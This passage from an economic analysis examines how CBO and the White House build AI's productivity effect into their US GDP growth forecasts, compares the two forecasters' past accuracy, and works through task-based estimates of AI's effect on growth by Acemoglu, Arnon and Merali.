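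The 0.1 point is also an average, so the boost may vary from year to year. For example, a boost that rose steadily from zero in 2026 to 0.2 point in 2036 would average 0.1 point. In its summary of the outlook, CBO links faster productivity growth to wider adoption of generative AI, which suggests a gradual rise.

### Why the estimate is small

Part of the reason is that adoption is at an early stage. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper completed mostly in June, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found that AI use was growing rapidly but that most firms still used it lightly or not at all. With few firms using it intensively, AI can't yet add much to national productivity.

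CBO's method is the other part of the reason. As Betz explained, CBO adds to its 25-year average only the effects of changes that "deviate significantly" from that period. The average already includes the gains from online retail, smartphones and cloud computing, so projecting it forward assumes that technologies of about that importance will keep arriving. An adjustment for AI should therefore cover only what AI adds beyond them.

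An adjustment of 0.1 percentage point is compatible with a larger contribution from AI. As a hypothetical example, suppose the 25-year average of TFP growth is 1.0 percent a year, of which older digital technologies supplied 0.3 point. If their contribution is now fading to 0.1 point and AI adds 0.3 point, total TFP growth is 1.1 percent, so the right adjustment is 0.1 point. CBO may not have reasoned this way.

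Some historical evidence supports this argument. Dynan and colleagues cite Jones's finding that output per person has grown at a fairly stable rate for 150 years, even though major technologies arrived at irregular intervals. The gains from each technology may have mostly replaced the fading gains from the one before. But AI might be a bigger change than any of its predecessors, and 150 years of stable growth can't rule that out.

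### The risk of counting the same gain twice

CBO's method works as long as the historical average excludes the gains from AI. As the years pass, the average will include them too, so adding the full AI adjustment would count some of them twice. The table shows how much TFP growth from AI the forecast would include if AI raised TFP growth by 0.1 percentage point every year and CBO kept adding the full 0.1 point to its average. It uses the two kinds of 25-year average from the previous section.

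| Years of AI gains in the data | AI's true effect | AI's effect in the forecast, equal weights | AI's effect in the forecast, weights favoring recent years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.10 points | 0.12 points | 0.14 points |
| 10 | 0.10 points | 0.14 points | 0.16 points |
| 25 | 0.10 points | 0.20 points | 0.20 points |

An error this small hardly matters for the next few outlooks, but it grows in proportion to the gain. If AI raised TFP growth by a full percentage point and CBO raised its adjustment to match, the forecast would be 0.4 to 0.6 point too high after ten years.

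CBO could avoid counting AI's effect twice by shrinking the adjustment as the average rises, or by removing AI's contribution from the historical data before averaging. Either approach requires knowing how much AI has contributed so far, which is hard to estimate. Carollo and colleagues judge that AI has had a small effect on aggregate productivity to date, and think the recent pickup probably reflects factors that predate the spread of generative AI.

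A pickup in TFP growth that AI didn't cause can lead to the same mistake sooner. If TFP grew 1 percentage point faster than average for two years, an equal-weight average would rise by 0.08 point, and an average that favors recent years would rise by 0.15 point. Either increase is about as large as the whole AI adjustment. If CBO also took those two years as evidence about AI and raised its adjustment, it would count the same growth twice.

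CBO also adjusts its TFP forecast for changes in research and development spending, which creates another overlap. AI companies spend heavily on research, so some of the benefit of AI could enter the forecast through that adjustment as well as the one for generative AI.

### Why the headline growth rate barely moved

Without the AI adjustment, CBO's ten-year average growth rate would have fallen to about 1.7 percent instead of staying at 1.8 percent. The match with the thirty-year average is a coincidence.

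The main offset is a smaller labor force due to lower immigration, which CBO expects to take about 0.1 percentage point a year off growth. The reduction would have been larger if CBO had not raised its immigration projections after September 2025.

With about 1 percent fewer workers producing about the same GDP, each worker has to produce about 1 percent more. Part of that increase now depends on AI, whose effects are harder to measure than the size of the workforce.

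Some workforce projections are much lower than CBO's. A National Foundation for American Policy study, cited by Fortune, found that falling immigration could leave the country with up to 15.7 million fewer workers by 2035 and reduce annual growth by almost a third. From a base of 1.8 percent, that would be a loss of 0.5 to 0.6 percentage points a year. To offset it, AI would have to add five or six times as much to growth as CBO assumes.

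CBO's forecast doesn't show productivity growth accelerating as AI spreads, either, since growth in output per worker slows after 2030. AI's effect is hard to see from the published growth rates alone.

### Criticism from both sides

Elmendorf, who directed CBO from 2009 to 2015, told the news service The Center Square in July 2026 that a forecast written now should include "a bigger boost" from AI than CBO's. He added, "I don't think anybody can know" the real number. The article describes CBO's 0.1 point as coming on top of TFP growth of 1.1 percent a year. The 1.1 percent probably already includes the 0.1 point, since Dynan and colleagues give 1.1 percent as CBO's projected average for the next three decades and add their own scenarios to it.

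Those scenarios add 0.5 or 1 percentage point a year to TFP growth. They are illustrations, and the economists decline to assign them probabilities. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic have estimated a gain of similar size. According to the Canadian bank BMO, they estimated in November 2025 that AI could add 1.1 points a year to TFP growth and 1.8 points to labor productivity growth, and early in 2026 they lowered the labor productivity estimate to between 1.0 and 1.2 points. BMO notes that Anthropic has an interest in optimistic estimates.

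The best argument for a larger number is that CBO's estimate covers only tools in production at the end of 2025. AI has improved quickly, and a ten-year forecast that assumes no useful new applications will almost certainly miss some. But better tools raise national output only when businesses change how they work. Dynan and colleagues also say public resistance could slow adoption. In a 2025 Pew survey, 50 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, and 10 percent were more excited than concerned.

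*America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, makes the opposite complaint, that CBO's adjustment puts an AI gain into revenue projections before the data clearly show one. The paper attributes the recent productivity figures largely to companies shedding surplus workers.

This is a fair warning about the recent data but a weaker objection to the adjustment. CBO's forecast runs to 2036, so a gain that isn't visible in 2026 can still arrive by then. Waiting for proof would mean relying on the slow-moving 25-year average alone. An AI gain that never came would also have a modest effect on the budget, raising deficits by around 1 percent of their projected total, based on the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's estimate of what an extra 0.1 point of growth is worth.

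CBO has not answered either criticism in detail. Its director, Phillip Swagel, testified to a Senate subcommittee in March, and CBO's later *Answers to Questions for the Record* (2026) covers federal spending, Medicare, household saving, tariffs and defense. Neither of the senators who submitted questions, Chuck Grassley and Elizabeth Warren, asked about AI. However, Fortune reported that CBO's February outlook lists growth from AI as one of the main uncertainties in the forecast.

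### What Swagel expects in the next forecast

At a Minneapolis Fed conference in October 2026, the bank's president, Neel Kashkari, asked Swagel whether AI could greatly speed up economic growth. According to Ma, Swagel answered that CBO had detected an increase in TFP, but that the stronger growth in the forecasts due early in 2027 would still not be enough to fix the deficit.

CBO's February forecast already includes the 0.1 point for AI, so when Swagel said that future forecasts will incorporate CBO's views on AI, he presumably meant a larger or more thorough estimate. The article gives no number, and CBO could detect faster TFP growth without being able to attribute it to AI.

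The 25-year average probably can't raise the forecast much by itself, because the fast growth of the early 2000s is about to drop out of it. A clearly stronger forecast would probably need a bigger adjustment for AI, a larger labor force or more investment.

If nothing else in the forecast changed, doubling the AI adjustment to 0.2 percentage points would raise average GDP growth from 1.8 to about 1.9 percent. Adding the half point in the milder scenarios from Dynan and colleagues instead would raise growth to about 2.3 percent. The full point in their most extreme scenario would raise it to about 2.8 percent, still below the White House's 3.0 percent.

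## The White House forecast of 3 percent, and how official forecasts have performed

The White House projects that real GDP will grow 3.5 percent in 2026, 3.1 percent a year from 2027 to 2029, 3.0 percent in 2030 and 2.9 percent a year after that. Growth averages 3.0 percent a year through 2036, with or without the strong first year. CBO projects an average of 1.8 percent for 2027 to 2036, which is 1.2 percentage points lower. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's claim that the country can outgrow its debt depends on growth much closer to the White House's figure than to CBO's.

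The administration finished its forecast in early November 2025. The government shutdown had delayed official statistics, so the latest GDP figures available were for the second quarter.

### How the White House gets to 3.0 percent

The forecast appears in the *Economic Report of the President*, the annual report of the president's Council of Economic Advisers. In the 2026 edition, the White House splits real output growth into six components that roughly add up to the total. The table compares the forecast with three earlier periods, in percentage points a year.

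| Component | 1953–2019 | 2007–2019 | 2019–2025 | Forecast, 2025–2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population aged 16 and over | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Labor force participation | 0.1 | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| Employed share of the labor force | 0.0 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| Average workweek | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.2 | 0.0 |
| Output per hour, nonfarm business | 2.1 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| Adjustment for the rest of the economy | −0.3 | −0.4 | 0.1 | −0.5 |
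| Real output | 3.0 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 3.0 |

The forecast matches the average growth rate from 1953 to 2019, but the sources of growth are very different. Hours worked, which the first four rows together measure, added about 1.3 points a year in those decades but add 0.4 in the forecast. Output per hour has to make up the difference, so the White House projects that it will grow 2.9 percent a year, a point faster than from 2019 to 2025.

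The last adjustment is needed because official statisticians assume that productivity doesn't grow in government and households, so when productivity in private business speeds up, the economy as a whole speeds up by less. The White House subtracts 0.5 point for this. From 2007 to 2019 the adjustment subtracted a quarter of business productivity growth, which would be about 0.7 point if business productivity grew 2.9 percent. From 2019 to 2025 it added slightly to growth, so past data don't establish the right size.

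The six rows of the forecast add up to 2.8 percent rather than 3.0. The White House attributes such differences to rounding, which could explain a gap this large only if nearly all of the rounding went the same way. In the three earlier periods, the rows add up to within 0.1 percentage point of the total.

The White House is fairly cautious about labor. It starts from the Social Security Administration's population projection, which predates the new immigration policy, and lowers population growth by 0.4 point in 2026, 0.2 in 2027 and 0.1 in each of the next two years. Even so, an average of 0.5 percent requires growth to recover from its present rate. The White House estimates that the population aged 16 and over was growing by 62,000 people a month in the year beginning July 2025, or about 0.3 percent a year. Federal Reserve staff put 2026 growth at 0.15 percent.

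The assumption of a stable workweek is more optimistic. The workweek shortened for decades as more women took jobs, working fewer hours than men on average, and as factories, where workweeks are long, employed a smaller share of workers. The White House expects both trends to stop. But manufacturing lost about 9,000 jobs a month in 2025, and the workweek shrank by 0.2 percent a year from 2019 to 2025. If it kept shrinking at that rate, growth would be about 0.2 percentage point lower.

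### Tax cuts, deregulation and AI

The White House gives three reasons for faster productivity growth: deregulation, the 2025 tax law and AI. It doesn't estimate how much each one contributes, so nobody can check each contribution against outside research.

The tax law works through capital deepening. It makes investment cheaper by permanently letting companies deduct the full cost of equipment and research in the year they pay for it, instead of over several years, and by giving new factories the same treatment for five years.

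CBO's growth model gives a sense of how much investment this would take. If TFP grows 1.1 percent a year, CBO's long-run average, capital deepening would have to supply the other 1.8 points of growth in output per hour. Capital has a weight of 0.3 in the model's production function, so capital per hour would have to grow 6 percent a year and nearly double by 2036. Business investment grew 5.5 percent in 2025, but that is growth in annual purchases, and the capital stock responds to them slowly. Without a decade-long investment boom, most of the acceleration would have to come from TFP.

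The administration and CBO also disagree about the law's cost. The *Trump CEA Projections Tracker*, from the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget (CRFB), compares estimates through 2034. The Council of Economic Advisers expects extra growth to offset more than half of the $4.0 trillion conventional cost, leaving $1.8 trillion. CBO's estimate rises from $4.1 trillion to $4.2 trillion when it includes economic effects. Other estimates that include growth range from $3.5 trillion to $4.0 trillion, so the Council's figure is about half of the lowest.

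The Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (January 2026) is the best guide to the administration's thinking on AI. It collects outside estimates of how much AI will raise the level of GDP, most of them over about ten years. They range from around 1 percent to 45 percent. Goldman Sachs expects 7 percent worldwide, and PricewaterhouseCoopers up to 15 percent.

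The gap between the White House and CBO forecasts is about 12 percent of GDP after ten years, and CBO's forecast already includes about 1 percent from AI. To close the gap alone, AI would have to raise GDP by 13 to 14 percent in a decade, about twice the Goldman Sachs estimate. The Council cites a 2010 estimate that information technology had raised US GDP by about 14 percent, so AI would need to match that within ten years. This is possible, and some estimates the Council lists are even higher, but it is near the top of the range.

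The Council argues that AI investment has already ruled out the lowest estimates, because it raised GDP by an annualized 1.3 percent in the first half of 2025. This is a weak argument. As the Council notes, the 1.3 percent measures spending on AI, before any gains from using it. The low estimates are about how much more workers will produce after ten years, and heavy spending now doesn't show that AI will raise their output by more than those estimates predict.

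The timing of the forecast growth is also hard to attribute to AI. The Council writes that new technologies raise output only after a delay, and that much of the productivity growth of the 1990s came from investments made in the 1970s and 1980s. AI should therefore add more to growth in the 2030s than in the 2020s, yet the White House expects the fastest growth first, with a slowdown after 2029. The forecast for the early years must therefore depend mostly on tax cuts, deregulation and the rebound from the shutdown.

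### Where the gap with CBO comes from

CBO doesn't use the same six components, but its employment projections give a rough split between labor and output per worker. In the table, the White House figure for output per worker is the 3.0 percent minus labor. All figures are averages for 2026 to 2036.

| Component | White House | CBO, February 2026 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor | 0.4 points | 0.3 points | 0.1 points |
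| Output per worker | 2.6 points | 1.5 points | 1.1 points |
| Real GDP | 3.0 percent | 1.8 percent | 1.2 points |

Output per worker accounts for more than nine-tenths of the gap between the two growth forecasts. Their projections of the size of the workforce are almost the same, even though the administration expects unemployment to fall to 3.7 percent in 2027 and stay there, while CBO expects 4.2 percent in the long run. Unemployment half a percentage point lower would make the economy about half a percent larger in 2036, which adds less than 0.05 percentage point a year to growth.

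The two forecasts also assume different policies. CBO's baseline keeps current law, while the White House counts on the president's proposals, including further deregulation, more energy production and policies to bring industry back to the United States. Both forecasts include the tax law, which Congress had already passed when they were made. The gap therefore comes from proposals not yet in force and from different judgments about how much the tax law and AI will affect growth. Without separate estimates for each policy, we cannot tell how much each of these contributes.

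Blue Chip's private forecasters can assume that some of the proposals will pass, but their forecasts are still much closer to CBO's than to the administration's. Econbrowser's *CBO, CEA-OMB-Treasury, and SPF GDP Forecasts* (2025) plotted an earlier version of the administration's forecast against CBO's and the median of the Survey of Professional Forecasters. The administration's forecast rose well above both in later years.

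### Does CBO usually underestimate growth?

Some critics say CBO habitually underestimates growth, which would put actual growth closer to the White House's figure. The Cato Institute made this complaint about the 1980s and late 1990s. An opinion piece in RealClearMarkets (2026) urged Congress to be skeptical of CBO because it has repeatedly underestimated tax revenue, including corporate tax receipts by 25 percent in fiscal 2022.

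However, revenue can exceed its forecast even when real growth does not. CBO and other forecasters greatly underestimated inflation in 2021 and 2022, and higher prices raise the profits and wages that the government taxes even if the economy produces no more, so testing the claim requires forecasts of real growth.

CBO (2023) makes that comparison in *CBO's Economic Forecasting Record*, a report that it updates every few years. It calculates each error by subtracting actual growth from projected growth, so a positive error means that the forecast was too high. In January 2017, for example, CBO projected average growth of 2.2 percent for 2017 and 2018. The economy grew 2.6 percent a year, so the error was −0.4 point. CBO then summarizes the errors in two main ways:

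- The average error is the sum of the errors divided by the number of forecasts. It shows whether a forecaster tends to be too high or too low.
- The root mean square error is the square root of the average squared error. It shows how far off the forecasts typically are, in either direction, and gives extra weight to large misses.

A forecaster who is 2 points too high one year and 2 points too low the next is unbiased, with an average error of zero, but not accurate, with a root mean square error of 2 points.

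The table gives the results for real output, in percentage points. The two-year forecasts date from 1980 to 2021 and the five-year forecasts from 1979 to 2018.

| Forecaster | Average error, two years | Root mean square error, two years | Average error, five years | Root mean square error, five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBO | 0.0 | 1.3 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| Administration | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
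| Blue Chip | 0.0 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

CBO's two-year forecasts have been about right on average and its five-year forecasts slightly too high, so it does not appear to habitually underestimate growth. Administrations of both parties have overestimated growth at both horizons, and by more than CBO. CBO has been about as accurate as Blue Chip, a demanding standard because averaging about 50 private forecasts cancels out many individual mistakes. CBO (2025) has since updated the report and added the Survey of Professional Forecasters to the comparison.

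The difference in accuracy between CBO and the administration is small. CBO ran statistical tests on 20 combinations of economic variable and forecast horizon, covering inflation, interest rates and wages as well as output. CBO's forecasts were significantly more accurate in four of them, and the administration's were significantly more accurate in none. Forty years contain only about eight separate five-year periods, so a few unusual episodes can determine the average.

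The White House publishes its own comparison, which starts in 2002 and shows larger errors for every forecaster. Two-year growth forecasts were too high by an average of 1.0 point for administrations and 0.4 point for both CBO and Blue Chip. The table also lists six-year errors of 1.3 points for administrations, 0.9 for CBO and 0.8 for Blue Chip. These appear under the real GDP heading but are labeled as consumer prices. They are probably growth errors, since the six-year inflation errors appear separately. The White House says administrations' forecasts miss partly because Congress doesn't enact everything in a president's budget.

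As a rule of thumb, CBO considers the bias in a set of forecasts large when the average error is at least 0.3 times the root mean square error. Over the full record, that ratio is about 0.2 for CBO's five-year growth forecasts and about 0.4 for the administration's. In the White House's figures since 2002, CBO's two-year forecasts are also over the threshold. If CBO has tended to err in one direction this century, it has overestimated growth.

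Recessions explain much of this. Forecasters rarely predict them, and CBO found far larger errors in forecasts published around the start of a recession, in 1981, 1990, 2001, 2008 and 2020. Since the early 1990s, recoveries have also been slower than forecasters expected. The White House forecast contains no recession, with growth of at least 2.9 percent every year. The average of 3.0 percent from 1953 to 2019 included several recessions, so the administration is in effect projecting better normal years than most in that period.

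The current gap between the White House and CBO forecasts is unusually large. Both forecasters' errors are measured against the same actual growth, so the difference between their average errors equals the average difference between their forecasts. Administrations were about 0.3 percentage point more optimistic than CBO at both horizons over the full period, and about 0.6 point more optimistic over two years since 2002. For 2026 to 2030, the White House projects growth of 3.2 percent a year and CBO projects 1.9 percent, a gap of 1.3 points, which is more than four times the full-period average.

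If CBO's five-year errors are normally distributed with a typical size of 1.1 points, growth has roughly a one in eight chance of reaching the White House's pace over those five years. This estimate is rough because it relies on a short record and assumes the future will resemble the past. A major change in productivity growth would break that assumption, and forecasters have missed every such change since the 1970s.

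### The missed turning points in productivity

Forecasts that extrapolate average productivity growth go wrong when the average changes. CBO identifies three such changes since the Second World War that caused large errors in growth forecasts. The table shows the error a forecaster would have made by projecting the old trend into the new period. The error in GDP growth is about three-quarters of the error in productivity growth, in line with the nonfarm business sector's share of GDP.

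| Period | Growth in output per hour | Error in GDP growth from projecting the previous trend |
|---|---|---|
| 1948–1973 | 2.8 percent | – |
| 1974–1996 | 1.5 percent | about 1.0 point too high |
| 1997–2005 | just over 3 percent | about 1.1 points too low |
| 2006–2022 | 1.4 percent | about 1.2 points too high |

These are estimates of the errors that simple extrapolation would have produced. Actual forecasters adjusted as evidence came in, and they made other mistakes too. The estimated errors are about as large as CBO's typical five-year error, so missing a change in productivity is enough to turn an ordinary forecast into a bad one.

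In the late 1990s, companies invested heavily in computers and technology improved quickly, but for the first several years forecasters kept projecting growth near the old trend. They underestimated growth and overestimated inflation, because an economy that produces more per hour can grow faster without pushing up prices. The Federal Reserve, which had to set interest rates before anyone could be sure the change was real, also tended to underpredict growth in the 1980s and 1990s. The critics' complaint was correct for those decades but has been out of date since 2000.

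The slowdown after 2005 caused errors in the opposite direction. A growth error of 1.2 percentage points a year adds up to nearly 13 percent of GDP after ten years. Coibion and colleagues found that GDP in 2017 was below CBO's 2007 projection by a similar amount. The match is partly coincidence, because the 2008 financial crisis caused much of the shortfall. Economists still don't fully understand the slowdown. The possible causes CBO lists are the severe recession and weak recovery, slower adoption of new technology, and slower growth in the labor force, which reduced investment.

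That last cause matters for the White House forecast because the administration expects investment to speed up, although the labor force will grow even more slowly over the next decade than it did after 2005. Both could happen, since tax breaks or useful AI could make it worthwhile to give each worker much more equipment. But companies with fewer new workers to equip have less reason to expand.

The White House is effectively forecasting a fourth change in the trend, from 1.9 percent in recent years to 2.9 percent. It says that the United States last sustained this pace from 1948 to 1963, but by CBO's measure, growth was at least as fast from 1997 to 2005. The acceleration of 1997 was also larger than the one the White House projects. But it was the only time the trend has risen in about 75 years, and the trend fell back after nine years.

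A better method might not have caught these changes in time. CBO notes that they come from capital investment, education and innovation, and that forecasters can easily identify them only several years later. *Hubris in Scorekeeping*, an essay on estimates of the 2025 tax law, argues that a forecast can be good when it is made and still miss. CBO's record is therefore good evidence that 1.8 percent is a sensible central estimate if the trend holds, but weak evidence about whether it will.

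### Growth since 2023

Growth has recently been faster than many forecasters expected. Measured from fourth quarter to fourth quarter, real GDP grew 3.4 percent in 2023, 2.4 percent in 2024 and 2.0 percent in 2025, an average of 2.6 percent. In February 2023, CBO projected average growth of 1.9 percent from 2023 to 2027, with a two-thirds chance of a result between 0.6 and 3.1 percent. For that projection to be right, growth in 2026 and 2027 would have to average only about 0.9 percent. The five-year average will almost certainly be above CBO's projection but within its range.

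Forecasters became more pessimistic during 2025 and were wrong to do so. In September, CBO cut its 2025 growth forecast from 1.9 to 1.4 percent after accounting for new economic data and new policies on taxes, tariffs and immigration. CRFB's *CBO Releases Economic Projections From 2025 to 2028* (2025) described the new forecast as showing a temporary slowdown. Blue Chip and the Federal Reserve projected 1.6 percent that fall, and the White House projected 1.8 percent in November.

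All of these forecasts were below the actual 2.0 percent, even though the shutdown held growth below its underlying rate. The Bureau of Economic Analysis estimates that federal employees' lost work took about 1.0 point off annualized fourth-quarter growth, or about a quarter of a point off growth for the year. Without that loss, the economy would have grown about 2.25 percent, more than 0.8 point above CBO's September forecast.

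This run of good results is some evidence against CBO's forecast, but much of the growth came from an expanding labor force, and that expansion has nearly stopped. Federal Reserve staff estimate that the potential labor force grew an average of 1.0 percent a year from 2023 to 2025. GDP growth averaged 2.6 percent, so output per potential worker grew about 1.6 percent a year, almost the same as in CBO's forecast for the coming decade. If the labor force had grown at its 2026 rate of 0.04 percent, the same productivity growth would have produced GDP growth of less than 2 percent.

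This explanation fits 2025 less well. Employers added only 10,000 jobs a month, which raised employment by less than 0.1 percent over the year, so nearly all of the 2.0 percent growth in GDP came from more output per job. Output per job grew well above the 1.5 percent a year in CBO's forecast for the coming decade, but below the 2.6 percent that the White House forecast requires every year until 2036.

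## Estimating AI's effect on growth from the tasks it can do

The White House expects AI to help raise output per hour by 2.9 percent a year, but it doesn't estimate AI's share of the increase. Economists who do estimate it usually start from the tasks people do at work. To estimate the gain in total factor productivity (TFP), they multiply the share of those tasks that AI can do, the fraction of those for which using it is profitable, and the savings from using it. Published estimates range from less than 0.1 to nearly 2 percentage points a year, although many use the same formula.

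### The formula

Arnon (2025), in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, a brief from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, breaks the calculation into four factors:

gain in TFP = E × P × S × L

- E is the share of tasks exposed to AI, meaning that AI could do all or a large part of them. Each task counts in proportion to what the economy spends on it, so an hour of a surgeon's work counts for more than an hour of a cashier's.
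- P is the share of exposed tasks where using AI costs less than it saves.
- S is the average saving in labor costs on those tasks.
- L is labor's share of the cost of those tasks. The rest pays for equipment, buildings and software.

Suppose that handling insurance claims accounts for 2 percent of the economy's costs, and labor makes up 60 percent of the cost of handling claims. Using AI is profitable for half of the claims, where it cuts labor costs by 30 percent. The gain is 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.0018, so the economy can produce about 0.18 percent more with the same workers and machines.

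The justification for multiplying in this way is a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. It gives the effect of many separate improvements on the whole economy:

growth in TFP = the sum, over all activities, of (the activity's sales ÷ GDP) × (growth in the activity's productivity)

Businesses sell to each other, so these weights add up to more than one. A task inside a business has no sales of its own, so task-based estimates use its share of GDP instead.

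Hulten's theorem holds exactly for very small improvements in an economy where prices equal the cost of producing one more unit and doubling every input doubles output. Businesses there already use workers and machines where they are worth most. When one task becomes slightly cheaper, moving people and equipment around adds almost nothing, so the gain comes almost entirely from the direct saving.

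The theorem is only an approximation for large improvements, and the error depends on how buyers respond. If legal research became very cheap, clients might order much more of it, and the economy would gain more than the formula predicts. If they instead ordered the same amount as before, legal research would shrink as a share of all costs, and each further improvement in it would be worth less.

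### Acemoglu's estimate

Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize, used this formula in the best-known low estimate, Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*. He took his inputs from other people's research:

- Exposure is 19.9 percent of tasks, based on a 2023 study by Eloundou and colleagues that scored how much of each task a large language model could do.
- AI pays in 23 percent of exposed tasks within ten years. This comes from Svanberg and colleagues, who studied computer vision and asked how much visual work would be worth automating, given the price of building the system.
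- The saving in labor costs is 27 percent, the average of a 14 percent gain among call center workers and a 40 percent gain on writing tasks.
- Labor's share of costs is 57 percent.

Multiplying the first two inputs shows that AI affects 4.6 percent of all tasks in ten years. Multiplying all four gives 0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 = 0.0070, a gain of 0.7 percent. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) quotes Acemoglu's first draft, which has a ceiling of 0.71 percent over ten years. Acemoglu later lowered the ceiling to 0.66 percent, or about 0.07 percentage point a year.

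Acemoglu argues that even that gain may be too high, because the early experiments tested tasks that are easy for AI to learn. A reply to a customer who wants a refund is either right or wrong, and AI can learn from thousands of past examples. Advice on whether to sue a business partner is harder to learn because it depends on the circumstances, and nobody finds out for years whether it was good. Allowing for such tasks lowers his estimate to 0.53 percent, but *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham 2025), a collection of estimates, quotes him as saying, "I don't think we should belittle 0.5 percent in 10 years."

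GDP rises by more than TFP because businesses invest in response. As in CBO's growth model, the total gain in the long run equals the TFP gain divided by labor's share:

- 0.53 ÷ 0.57 = 0.93 percent
- 0.66 ÷ 0.57 = 1.16 percent

These match Acemoglu's range for the gain in GDP, about 0.9 to 1.2 percent over ten years. If AI also sets off an investment boom, the range rises to 1.4 to 1.6 percent. Households gain less than the increase in GDP, because the country has to pay for the extra data centers and equipment by consuming less or borrowing from abroad.

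CBO's allowance for AI adds about 1 percent to GDP by 2036, almost the same as Acemoglu's estimate. CBO hasn't published a task-based calculation, so the match may be a coincidence, but anyone who thinks Acemoglu's inputs are too low should probably also think CBO's 0.1 percentage point a year is too low.

### Changing one input at a time

The formula multiplies its inputs, so errors in them compound. If exposure, the share of tasks where AI is cost-effective, and the cost saving were each twice as high as Acemoglu assumed, the gain would be eight times as large. The table starts from Acemoglu's original inputs and keeps labor's share at 57 percent throughout.

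| Change | Exposed | AI pays | Saving | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.9 percent | 23 percent | 27 percent | 0.7 percent |
| Larger saving | 19.9 percent | 23 percent | 40 percent | 1.0 percent |
| Wider exposure | 40 percent | 23 percent | 27 percent | 1.4 percent |
| AI pays in half of exposed tasks | 19.9 percent | 50 percent | 27 percent | 1.5 percent |
| AI pays in all exposed tasks | 19.9 percent | 100 percent | 27 percent | 3.1 percent |
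| Wider exposure, larger saving, AI pays in half | 40 percent | 50 percent | 40 percent | 4.6 percent |
| Wider exposure, larger saving, AI pays in all | 40 percent | 100 percent | 40 percent | 9.1 percent |

Arnon's exposure figure of 40 percent and Acemoglu's 19.9 percent come from the same study, by Eloundou and colleagues, who sorted tasks into five groups by how much of the task AI could complete at high quality: none, less than half, 50 to 90 percent, 90 to 99 percent, or all of it. To make comparisons easier, they scored the groups 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Acemoglu read the scores as percentages, so he took 0.5 to mean that AI could do only half of a task and left that group out. Arnon used the original definitions, counting that group at 70 percent and raising the next from 75 to 95 percent.

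Arnon's reading is closer to what the original study measured, so 40 percent is the better figure for overall exposure. Across jobs, exposure ranges from 75.5 percent of tasks in office and administrative work to 2.6 percent in building and grounds cleaning. Including tasks of which AI could do less than half, at a quarter of their weight, raises overall exposure to 48 percent and Arnon's estimate of the TFP gain by 2075 from 3.7 to 4.4 percent.

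Arnon keeps the 23 percent figure for tasks where AI is profitable, assumes savings that grow from 25 to 40 percent over the coming decades, and adds a timeline for adoption. Within a decade of the arrival of personal computers, the internet and cloud computing, 40 to 50 percent of workers were using each technology at work, and adoption then slowed sharply. If AI follows a similar path, it adds 0.01 percentage point to TFP growth in 2025, 0.09 in 2027, 0.18 in 2030 and about 0.2 at its peak in 2032. The contribution falls to around 0.1 point by the end of the 2030s and eventually to about 0.04. TFP is 1.5 percent higher by 2035, and nearly 3 percent higher by 2055, than it would be without AI.

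The shape of Arnon's path also matters for CBO's thirty-year forecast, because AI's projected contribution averages roughly half as much from 2035 to 2055 as in the first decade.

Arnon gives the same 1.5 percent for TFP and GDP, so the estimate leaves out the investment that higher productivity would bring. Including that investment would raise the GDP gain in 2035 to somewhat more than 2 percent, about twice CBO's figure.

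### Getting to 20 percent

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025), a December working paper, uses Acemoglu's framework and estimates a gain about thirty times as large. Merali ran an experiment in which more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers each completed a task from their profession, such as revising a financial report or evaluating a vendor contract, with one of thirteen AI models or with no AI. The tasks took 26 minutes on average. Participants earned $15 for acceptable work and another $15 if an expert graded it highly.

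Leaving out the bonus, people with AI earned 81.3 percent more per minute than people without it. The newer the model, the faster they worked, with each year of model progress cutting the time for a task by about 8 percent. Merali projects this trend forward and takes the fifth year as an average for the decade. By then, people with AI would be 1.813 ÷ 0.92⁵ = 2.75 times as productive as people without it, a gain of 175 percent. The paper then multiplies three numbers:

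0.199 × 1.751 × 0.57 = 0.199, or about 20 percent

Merali leaves out the 23 percent share of tasks where AI is profitable. He assumes that AI is always profitable, because running a model costs very little compared with a professional's wage and the cost is falling quickly. Including the 23 percent share would lower the estimate to 4.6 percent.

Merali has a point about the 23 percent figure, which describes vision systems that a company has to commission and install. A chatbot subscription costs a few dollars a week and requires nothing to be built, so a figure well above 23 percent seems reasonable for language models. But in Acemoglu's estimate, the figure also represents how far adoption gets in ten years. Setting it to 100 percent assumes that every business uses AI on every task where it could, and according to Arnon, no earlier workplace technology came close to that in its first decade.

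The 175 percent figure is also a problem because Hulten's theorem applies to small improvements, for which the percentage gain in speed and the percentage saving in cost are nearly equal. A worker who is 10 percent faster needs 9 percent less time, but one who is 175 percent faster needs 64 percent less, and a saving can never exceed 100 percent.

The work that Merali counts as exposed costs 0.199 × 0.57, or 11.3 percent, of GDP. If AI did all of it for free and the economy kept producing the same mix of things, current output would cost 88.7 percent as much to produce, a gain of 12.8 percent. A gain of 20 percent is therefore impossible unless people buy much more of whatever AI makes cheap, but Merali states that the paper holds the task structure of the economy fixed. The table shows what the experiment's results imply under other assumptions.

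| Assumption | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|
| Merali's published calculation | 19.9 percent |
| Spending on exposed tasks stays the same share of the total | 12.2 percent |
| The mix of tasks stays the same | 7.8 percent |
| The mix of tasks stays the same and AI pays in 23 percent of exposed tasks | 1.7 percent |

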